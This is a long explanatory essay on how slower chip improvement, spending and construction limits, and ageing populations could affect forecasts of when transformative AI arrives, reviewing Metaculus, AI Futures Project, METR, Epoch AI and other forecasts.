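# Slower computing progress, ageing populations and the arrival of transformative AI

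## What forecasters expect and what a slowdown would change

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and the pace of research about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many forecasters expect it within years or a few decades, and most of them get their dates by extending past trends. Computing power has grown fast, AI has improved along with it, and companies have so far found the money, electricity and skilled staff to continue. If any of these runs short, the dates may be wrong. Chips may improve more slowly than they used to, investors may refuse to fund further increases in spending, and many countries have ageing populations that will later shrink. How much this should change a forecast depends partly on which event it predicts, and forecasters have chosen quite different events.

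### The targets

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do the full range of mental work that people do. *The future of AI*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, uses "AGI" and "transformative AI" as names for the same threshold. It is safer to distinguish them, because a system could have the abilities of AGI before it had transformed the world. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median forecast in October 2026 was that the world economy would be growing by 7.4% a year five years after AGI, with quartiles at 3.4% and 11.6%. Recent growth has been around 3%, so at the lower quartile AGI would have hardly any visible effect on growth. Only 35 people had answered, so these figures are rough. In a debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one forecaster gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. His central scenario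 allowed up to ten more years before AI was actually doing half of them.

Full automation of AI research is a narrower event, since an AI company could automate all its research while hospitals and building sites carried on as before. Forecasters watch this milestone because they expect wider automation to follow quickly, but that is a further assumption. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the date of full automation from whether progress would then keep accelerating, and thinks the latter "could still go either way".

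The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses several milestones for AI progress. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, uses 99% automation of AI research and development as the milestone for his forecast in METR's *Notes*.

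Metaculus asks forecasters about two kinds of "general AI". The Decoder describes the weak kind as a single system that can do tasks a typical college graduate finds easy, such as the mathematics part of a US college entrance exam, and can explain how it works. The full kind must also pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges ask hard questions and can send images and audio, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another platform. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026).

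In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts carried out the largest survey of researchers, questioning 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. It asked some about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as AI that, unaided, does every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

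| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Target | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | October 2026 | Weakly general AI | Median September 2027 (quartiles September 2026 and November 2029) |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | General AI | Median November 2030 (quartiles March 2028 and October 2036) |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
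| Kwa, at METR | February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Hassabis, in Kanchwala | 2026 | AGI | Within two to three years |
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | Full automation of labor | 50% by 2116 |

The last two rows are a reason to be wary of survey medians. A machine that does every task better than people can presumably do every job better too, yet the answers lie 69 years apart. The prediction-market question *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance* lists the 2116 figure and includes the same criticism. The survey answers are also unstable. VentureBeat noted that the date for high-level machine intelligence had come forward by 13 years since the 2022 edition. Researchers also seem to have greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.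 *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 of them, the median date for AI solving an open problem of Millennium Prize rank was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

At the start of 2025, forecasters were predicting earlier dates for AGI. OpenAI had just released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, recalls that Hassabis then expected AGI in three to five years and that the Metaculus median for general AI was July 2031. By February, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. By January 2026 it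 was later, at November 2033.

Two of Wiblin's explanations concern computing power. More than two thirds of the reasoning models' improvement came from letting them think for longer, which takes chips every time someone asks a question. Going from no thinking time to a minute was feasible, but the world did not have enough chips for ten or a hundred minutes in ordinary use. Training by trial and error had also produced large gains, but it was extremely inefficient. Wiblin cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that it might use computing a millionth as efficiently as the older method of learning to predict text. So a shortage of computing was already part of the reason forecasters moved their dates back. Wiblin is not very confident in this story, since the companies have usually found something new to scale once the old thing stopped producing gains.

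Specialists also moved their forecasts later. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the estimated chance of full automation of AI research before 2028, because automation that soon would now probably require a breakthrough that broke the trend. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had.

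By March 2026, forecasts were shortening again. That month Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged that her January forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". The Metaculus median was back to September 2032 in March, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, and reached November 2030 by late October. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the spring, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened the group's forecasts slightly again in August. When Todd scored 18 months of predictions in October, he found that experts, the public and superforecasters (people with the best records in geopolitical forecasting) had mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies had generally been slightly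 too optimistic.

The biggest jump came in November and rests mainly on one document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had historically, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. He had also given a 50% chance to a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. All of them now expect one in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI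 research right now* that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, gives superintelligence within a year.

These revisions deserve somewhat less weight than they would on stronger evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and it all comes from one company. Cotra, who works at METR, had not seen the unredacted version. Lifland and colleagues' methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several start from the same METR estimate, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The Metaculus medians in the table, however, predate the report and would probably be earlier now.

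Forecasts changed less over the full two years than the shifts in mood suggest. The Metaculus median moved more than two years later, then returned to about where it began. Hassabis's "three to five years" of early 2025 and his "two to three years" of 2026 point to much the same calendar years. Changes over a longer period are large. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Kokotajlo's median from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020, though what he was forecasting changed during that time.

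### From money to capability

Nearly all these forecasters assume the same cycle, in which money buys chips, and chips and electricity provide compute, the amount of calculation used to train, test or run AI. Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. In this cycle, compute and better algorithms make AI more capable, and capable AI earns the money for the next round of spending.

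AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most people expected. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

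For a single training run, the step from money to compute is a multiplication:

training compute = spending × price-performance × length of the run

Spending is the dollar value of the chips used for the run, price-performance is the number of operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys, and the length of the run is in seconds. The formula leaves out the share of their top speed that chips reach in practice, so it treats that share as constant. Yearly growth factors multiply in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that spending triples each year, price-performance rises by a factor of 1.4 and runs get 1.2 times as long. Training compute then grows about fivefold a year. If chips stop improving, it still grows 3.6-fold. If spending stops growing instead, it grows about 1.7-fold. With numbers like these, a financial limit slows growth far more than a technical one, although the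 technical one may last longer.

Price-performance differs from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Better chip designs can raise price-performance without more transistors, and a manufacturer with few rivals can hold it down by charging more. Because of the lead time between deciding to build computing capacity and first using it, a cut in investment today would affect training runs only later.

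Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same result with less compute. Cotra measures overall capability by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from such methods. A compute slowdown is a fall in the yearly growth rate of compute, not in compute itself. It need not slow AI by the same amount, because faster algorithmic progress could compensate. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a compute slowdown could also slow algorithmic progress.

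Capability has no natural unit. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score, and METR used Anthropic's in-house version of it for the November estimate. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training, so lower is better.

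### Slower, later, never

People often confuse three claims: that AI progress will slow, that transformative AI will come later than forecast, and that it will never come. Suppose a milestone needs a thousand times today's effective compute. It is three years away if effective compute grows tenfold a year and about five years away if it grows fourfold, so the slowdown delays it by two years. If the milestone needs only ten times today's effective compute, the same slowdown delays it by about eight months. If growth slows only after the milestone is reached, the date does not change. For transformative AI never to arrive, either growth would have to slow so quickly that effective compute never reached the required level, or compute and algorithms of the present kind would have to be unable to produce it.

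Wiblin thinks 2028 to 2032 may be decisive, because until 2032 the AI industry can draw chips, electricity and technical staff away from other uses. If current growth continues, little will be left to draw on by then, and the next model might cost $1 trillion or $10 trillion to train. After that he expects slower progress that depends on building more chip factories, but he still thinks AGI would almost certainly arrive. Even Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who used to run Epoch AI, expected AGI eventually, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that it was about three decades off. Some forecasts already include a slowdown. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expect growth in training compute and human labour to slow, and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project describe the same assumption in the group's model.

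Arguments about population should also distinguish ageing from decline. A population ages when the share of old people rises, which can happen while the total is still growing. It declines when the total falls. This follows if fertility stays below about 2.1 children per woman, though often decades later, because the large generations already born take a long time to die. Ageing could affect AI soon, through the supply of workers, savings and public money. Decline would mostly affect the number of researchers in the second half of the century, which matters here only if transformative AI has not arrived by then.

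Those who expect a shortfall disagree about what will run short first. Some think chips have little room left to improve. Others think the first limit will be money and construction time, or electricity and sites for data centres. Some economists argue that a shrinking population will end innovation. Their opponents reply either that the trends will last long enough to reach transformative AI or that AI will replace whatever is missing, especially research labour. Both camps also have to explain how closely capability follows compute when compute grows more slowly.

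## The case that computer chips are running out of improvement

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Ten years later he revised this to a doubling every two years, the pace now known as Moore's law. For decades transistors also became faster, cheaper and more energy-efficient, so people came to use the name for all of these improvements. The improvements no longer happen together, which is why one expert can call Moore's law dead while another points out that transistor counts are still rising.

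### What ended, and when

The gains in speed and power efficiency from shrinking transistors were the first to slow. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion. If every length shrinks by 30%, each transistor takes up half the area and uses half the power, so twice as many fit on a chip without making it hotter, and each switches about 40% faster. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down around 2005 because designers could not lower the voltage much further. Transistors built for very low voltages leak current even when they are off. Clock speeds have risen little since then, and designers have instead used the extra transistors to add processors that work side by side. This suits AI because running a neural network consists mostly of multiplications that can be done in parallel.

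Density has kept improving, but more slowly and unevenly. The small memory cells that hold data next to a chip's arithmetic circuits have barely shrunk in recent generations. At TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, a cell in the main 3-nanometre process was the same size as in the 5-nanometre process before it. (These names no longer correspond to any length on the chip.) AI chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so memory that does not shrink limits their performance.

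Cost is the most disputed part of the case. Transistors used to get much cheaper with every generation of chips. By some industry estimates, that stopped in the early 2010s because each new manufacturing process needs more steps and far more expensive machines. Manufacturers have contested those estimates. If the estimates are right, a new generation still gives a better chip, but the buyer pays for most of the extra transistors.

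### Eighteen times the effort

Even while Moore's law held, it took more and more work to sustain. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, then divided it by the wage of highly educated workers. The result is an "effective number of researchers", the number the money could have hired. They define research productivity as

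research productivity = growth rate of chip density ÷ effective number of researchers

Between 1971 and 2014, the growth rate stayed about the same while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

The exact figure depends on which research is counted. Conglomerates such as Samsung and IBM do much research unrelated to transistor density. Bloom and colleagues tried several ways of excluding it, and their industry-wide estimates range from 8-fold to 26-fold. They also assumed that density grew at a constant rate instead of estimating its growth year by year. If Moore's law was already slowing by 2014, research productivity fell by more than they estimated.

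The implications for the future are less clear. If research effort had stopped growing in 2014 and productivity had continued to fall at the same rate, growth in density would have halved by about 2024, a serious slowdown but not a halt. Even that may be too pessimistic, since Bloom and colleagues suspect that productivity falls so quickly in semiconductors because the industry expands its research so quickly and uses up the available ideas. The industry did find the extra researchers for more than forty years, because better chips paid for them, and the AI boom has given it more reason to continue.

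### Diminishing returns and the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad builds on this result in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. He considers an 18-fold rise in effort unsustainable and writes that most forecasters think Moore's law has already ended or will end this decade.

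A *Summary* of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum sets out his further arguments about hardware. Circuits need more energy and overheat, chip factories have become extremely expensive, and the smallest transistor features are about ten atoms across. A single component that resists improvement can also limit the speed of a whole process. Thorstad also argues that more computing adds disappointingly little intelligence. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing have brought roughly linear gains. If that holds generally, AI needs exponential growth in compute just to keep improving steadily, so a compute slowdown would be worse than it looks.

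These arguments are stronger against a singularity than against transformative AI. Thorstad is disputing that self-improving AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people through a long period of accelerating growth. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and such an AI could be transformative without a singularity. Linear gains on a test can also have very uneven practical effects, since a slight improvement in reliability may take a model from being useless for a job to doing all of it.

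Diminishing returns also do not determine whether progress accelerates. In the comments on the *Summary*, one reader noted that improvements can come faster even as each becomes harder, if AI adds research labour faster than the problems get harder. Whether it does is an empirical question that cannot be answered from the record of chips up to 2014, because people did nearly all of that research.

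Magnus Vinding makes a more testable case in his 2021 essay *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*. He expected Moore's law to end within a few years and pointed to a ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. The slowest machine on the list had improved exponentially until about 2010, and the fastest until about 2013, but both then fell behind their earlier trends. By the time he wrote, all 500 machines combined were slower than the fastest one alone would have been if its earlier trend had continued. He did not think software could make up for the slowdown, because its progress seemed to depend largely on hardware.

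Vinding considered one obvious counterexample, the rapid growth of the largest AI training runs from 2012 to 2018. He thought this growth had stopped after 2018 and had been largely unsustainable, citing DeepMind's losses, which rose from $154 million in 2016 to $572 million in 2018. This was badly wrong. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, about 10,000-fold in all. Vinding may well have been right about the supercomputers. But buyers of AI chips responded to slower hardware progress by buying vastly more hardware, and the trend in government and university machines was a poor guide to their spending.

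### The 0.4% forecast

The most detailed pessimistic forecast based on hardware is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an OpenAI engineer with a doctorate in applied physics. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour. That includes physical work, so it requires good, cheap robots, and it is a stricter standard than an economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

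They put computer hardware about five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000, behind the brain in cost and energy. They expected chips to gain at most two orders of magnitude in the next 15 years. On those figures better chips could not close the gap by 2043, and most of the difference would have to come from algorithms that use computation more efficiently than the brain does. They gave this a low probability and multiplied it by nine others:

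| Step, by 2043 | Probability if the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI exist | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
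| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The usual objection is that the steps are not independent. A world with excellent algorithms will probably also have low running costs and many chip factories, so multiplying the separate probabilities gives too low a result. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had allowed for this by making each number conditional on success in the earlier steps. Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid even when the steps are strongly correlated. They said their forecast for chip production would have been far below 46% without that condition.

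The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on whether anyone can estimate ten steps in a row while imagining each time that the earlier ones have already happened. Much of the danger from war, for example, comes from the concentration of chip-making in Taiwan. If the world has already expanded chip production massively, Taiwan probably matters less, and a 30% chance that war derails progress looks too high. When a commenter raised this, the authors agreed that they might have relied too much on today's distribution of factories. Small errors compound across the steps. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, while ten at 90% give 35%, and few people can reliably tell an 80% chance from a 90% one two decades ahead.

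Another commenter objected that requiring every step to succeed separately ignores how success in one can make up for failure in another, as when very efficient algorithms make up for mediocre chips. The commenter compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by requiring all five to be above average, which gives 1 in 32 instead of the correct 1 in 2. Others noticed that the list contains five events that could derail AI progress and none that could speed it up. Adding three accelerating events, such as a race between states or a surge of investment, each with a 5% chance, raises the total from 0.4% to about 14%. The authors accepted that this was reasonable.

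The running-cost step affects the final estimate less than one might expect, given how central it seems to the hardware argument. Removing it raises the estimate only to 2.5%, and removing chip and power production as well raises it to about 5%. The estimate is low mostly because it multiplies the probabilities of so many steps, so more optimism about chips would not have changed the conclusion much.

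### What has happened to the cost of AI

Three and a half years later, the hardware forecast has held up fairly well. A hundredfold gain in 15 years is 36% a year, and the measured rate has been only somewhat higher. The cost of using AI has fallen much faster. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that the price of equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found prices falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another that found they fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, and 3.2-fold a year on AIME 2024, a harder competition.

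These estimates vary enormously, and the highest probably reflect particular benchmarks more than work in general. Prices also depend on competition between companies, and newer models often use far more text to answer a question, so the cost of a finished task falls less than the price per word. But even the lowest estimate is far above what chips alone could deliver. The rest must come from smaller models, better training, better software and thinner profit margins.

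This weakens the comparison with the brain, though it doesn't show that AI will do nearly all human work for $25 an hour by 2043. One critic read the forecast as implying that a single signal across a synapse is equivalent to between one and ten million arithmetic operations. By that measure, GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, should have performed like a brain with about a thousand neurons, and matching human vision should have taken millions of times more compute than anyone had used. Neither fits what AI could already do in 2023. The five orders of magnitude may be a fair estimate of what it would take to imitate a brain in detail, but AI companies are not trying to do that.

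### What a dollar of chips buys

The most direct evidence on whether chips are running out of improvement is how much performance buyers get for their money. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* uses sales, prices and specifications for 24 AI chips to divide the total performance of the chips sold by the total spent on them, adjusted for inflation, in each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025. Performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). It therefore doubled every 1.7 years, slightly faster than the two-year doubling in Moore's law.

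Three years is a short period, and it covers essentially one change of chip generation. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then jumped as Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, replaced its H100 with the Blackwell generation. Chips bought in 2025 were on average 91% better value than those bought in 2024. The estimate of 49% a year is fragile because it depends so much on one product, and comparing only the first and last quarters lowers it to about 40%.

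Over a longer period, though, Nvidia's chips became about 37 times better value, because the GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as fast. That is again an improvement of 49% a year. These figures show no sign that AI chips improved more slowly in the 2020s than in the late 2010s, although density gains had slowed and Dennard scaling had long since ended.

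Much of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than smaller transistors. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long argued that this is the normal pattern. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe his view that each technology levels off while its successors keep the overall growth exponential. They treat this as a belief about history more than a technical finding, and that seems right. It fits chips well so far, but nothing guarantees the next successor, and the known ones have limits of their own:

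- **Specialised design.** Since 2017 Nvidia's AI chips have contained circuits built only to multiply matrices, the main operation in neural networks. This produced a very large gain, but designers cannot make the switch twice.
- **Lower precision.** Neural networks tolerate rough arithmetic, so companies have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and sometimes 4 bits. Each halving roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can do. Epoch AI multiplies speed by the number of bits, so its 49% mostly leaves this gain out, and real progress has been faster. From 4 bits, however, there are only two halvings left.
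- **Packaging.** Manufacturers join several pieces of silicon and stacks of memory in one package, which lets data move between them quickly. A Blackwell chip contains two pieces, each close to the largest size that the manufacturing equipment can print. This makes chips much faster, but the customer still pays for all the silicon.

Lower prices are another possible source of gains. Epoch AI finds that Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. The comparison favours Google because it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's price includes a large profit. But it also shows how much of the cost of AI computing is profit margin. If competition removed the whole difference, the one-time gain would equal a little over two years of progress at the current rate.

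Peak arithmetic speed also leaves out much of what users care about. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Faster memory and better connections between chips could explain a gap like that, and neither depends much on transistor density.

Memory also provides the best recent evidence for the pessimists' view. AI chips need large amounts of it, and memory prices rose steeply from late 2025 into 2026 as demand from data centres outran production. Epoch AI's figures would miss this increase because they end in 2025 and give most chips a single fixed price. The shortage is not a physical limit, and new factories should eventually relieve it, but buyers in 2026 still get less computing for each dollar, as they would if technical progress had slowed.

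### The physical floor

Physics sets one hard limit on how far chips can improve. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

An H100 uses about 700 watts and can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is more than 200 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. The comparison exaggerates the room for improvement, since a single multiplication erases many bits inside the chip. If it erases a few thousand, the chip uses around 100,000 times the minimum energy.

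Ordinary silicon chips will stop improving well before that limit. Their transistors need enough voltage to work reliably, and moving data along wires uses energy however small the transistors are. Energy efficiency is also improving more slowly than price. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does nearly three times as many 16-bit operations per joule as its A100 of 2020, a gain of about 30% a year. At that rate, chips would take more than forty years to improve by the full five orders of magnitude, but they would reach a practical limit a hundred times better than today's chips in less than twenty. Physical limits are therefore a good reason to doubt that the trend will last until 2060, but a weak reason to doubt that it will last until 2030.

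### What a halt would do

For forecasts, it matters less whether chips are slowing than how much of the growth in compute they provide. In the rounded example given earlier, a complete halt in chip improvement left 3.6-fold growth. The latest figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* are fivefold yearly growth for training compute and 1.49-fold for price-performance, so a halt would leave slightly less:

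5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4

Across the confidence interval for price-performance, the answer ranges from 3.0 to 3.7. As a check, the same source estimates that the cost of training runs grows 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives about 5.2, close to the measured growth in compute, so most of that growth has come from higher spending.

At the present rate, training compute increases a thousandfold in 4.3 years. If price-performance stopped improving immediately, the same increase would take 5.7 years, a delay of less than a year and a half. That is the most extreme version of the chip argument, and hardly anyone defends it. If improvement slowed to 20% a year, which is more plausible, the delay would be about eight months.

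The argument is stronger over longer periods. After ten years without better chips, the same money would buy about one fiftieth of the computing it would have bought if chips had kept improving on trend. The argument is strongest if spending stops growing, because better chips are then almost the only remaining source of growth in compute. If spending and the length of training runs stay constant, a thousandfold increase in compute takes 17 years at the current rate of chip improvement and 38 years at 20% a year.

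## The case that money and construction time will slow the growth of compute

Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending, so future growth depends on how long companies can keep raising their budgets and how quickly they can turn the money into working data centres. Either limit could slow growth on its own. Investors may become unwilling to fund larger budgets while chips and sites are still available, or companies may have enough money but wait years for buildings and factories.

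### Building in stages

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in September 2025, argued that uncertain returns and slow construction reinforce each other. Nobody knows what a thousand times more compute would earn, but it would cost at least a thousand times as much. Hardware for the second phase of Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, had already cost nearly $10 billion. The economic model GATE implies that the best policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI today. Investors are far more cautious, and they reacted with disbelief when Sam Altman of OpenAI tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024.

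Edelman and Ho therefore expect companies to grow roughly tenfold at a time, see what the new models earn, and only then decide on the next increase. How long each round takes depends on the lead time, which they count from the planning of a project to the deployment of the model. Their estimates rise steeply with scale:

| Main constraint | A company's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
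| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Cloud companies rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips at a few days' notice, but a buyer of tens of thousands has to negotiate and wait for delivery. Housing hundreds of thousands of chips often requires a new building. An investment of $300 billion could require tens or hundreds of millions of chips, but TSMC made one to two million H100s in 2024. US chip factories have taken about 2.5 years to build, and permits can add several more years.

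Together, these estimates imply that lead time grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing 2.2-fold a year. Edelman and Ho calculated that this trend would produce a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but that longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

The rule as they state it puts the trillion-dollar cluster in late 2032 rather than 2035. At 2.2-fold a year, growing from $15 billion in September 2025 to $1 trillion takes 5.3 years, until the start of 2031. That is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 powers of ten, so adding a year per tenfold increase delays the date by 1.8 years. The date reaches 2035 only if the delays accumulate, as they do in the explanation of the chart. One way to model this is to add all the lead time accumulated so far to the year each 2.2-fold increase would otherwise take. The first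 increase then takes a year, the second 1.3 years and the fifth 2.4 years, and the cluster arrives at the start of 2035.

Which of those dates is right depends on how investors behave. The cluster arrives in 2035 if they wait for the results of each round before paying for the next, but in 2032 if the company keeps ordering on trend and receives each order later. Edelman and Ho are inconsistent about the size of the effect. Near the end they say lead times might grow by only 4 months per tenfold increase "instead of 8 months", but everywhere else they use a year. Even if delays accumulate, 8 months gives late 2033 and 4 months gives spring 2032.

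### If budgets stop growing

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) makes a simpler argument, that companies will eventually be unable to raise their budgets further. Nesov compared the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022, which had about 24,000 Nvidia chips, with the one OpenAI planned for 2026 in Abilene, Texas, which would have 400,000 to 500,000 much better chips. That is about a 160-fold increase in computing power over four years, or 3.55-fold a year. The cost of a leading system was rising 2.35-fold a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to about $25 billion in 2026. If that continued, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he thought just about possible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought impossible unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

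Once spending levels off, Nesov expected compute to grow 1.4-fold a year, at the pace of chip improvement. Its doubling time would lengthen from under seven months to about two years, which is what he means by growth three to four times slower. Training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. At the 49% a year that Epoch AI has since measured, that increase would take 19 years instead of 22, which hardly changes the argument.

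Readers who replied to his post moderated the conclusion. One based the calculation on chip supply instead of budgets, and expected production to grow 1.3-fold a year and chips to improve 1.2-fold, which together give 1.56-fold growth and a slowdown by a factor of 2.8. Another pointed out that companies need time to exploit the compute they already have, so a sharp slowdown by 2029 might not be obvious in AI progress until 2031 or 2032. Readers also expected Nvidia's profit margins to shrink, but Nesov replied that removing them entirely would save less than three of the 22 years.

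He expected good text to run out at about the same time. By his estimate, an efficient model trained on the 2028 system would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens (word fragments), while Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, contained about 240 trillion. Companies can repeat text several times or train on video, but at that scale extra compute might improve models less than it did before.

Nesov's forecast for 2026 was good. In June, Epoch AI expected Abilene to reach the computing power of about a million H100s in November, almost exactly what he had calculated. It is too early to judge whether the slowdown will happen, but his budget figures already look less prohibitive than they did in 2025, as the largest companies' spending, discussed below, shows.

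### Training runs cannot get much longer

A company can also increase training compute by running its chips for longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

This has to end because chips and algorithms keep improving while a run is in progress. A company that starts later can use better ones. Suppose a run of T years has to finish on a fixed date. Its effective compute is proportional to

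T × e^(−gT)

where g is the combined rate at which hardware and algorithms improve. The first factor rewards a longer run and the second penalises an early start. The product is largest when T = 1/g. With algorithms improving threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months. That matches Epoch AI's central estimate, which has a range of 6 to 14 months. On trend, runs reach this limit in May 2027, though any date from August 2025 to September 2029 is plausible.

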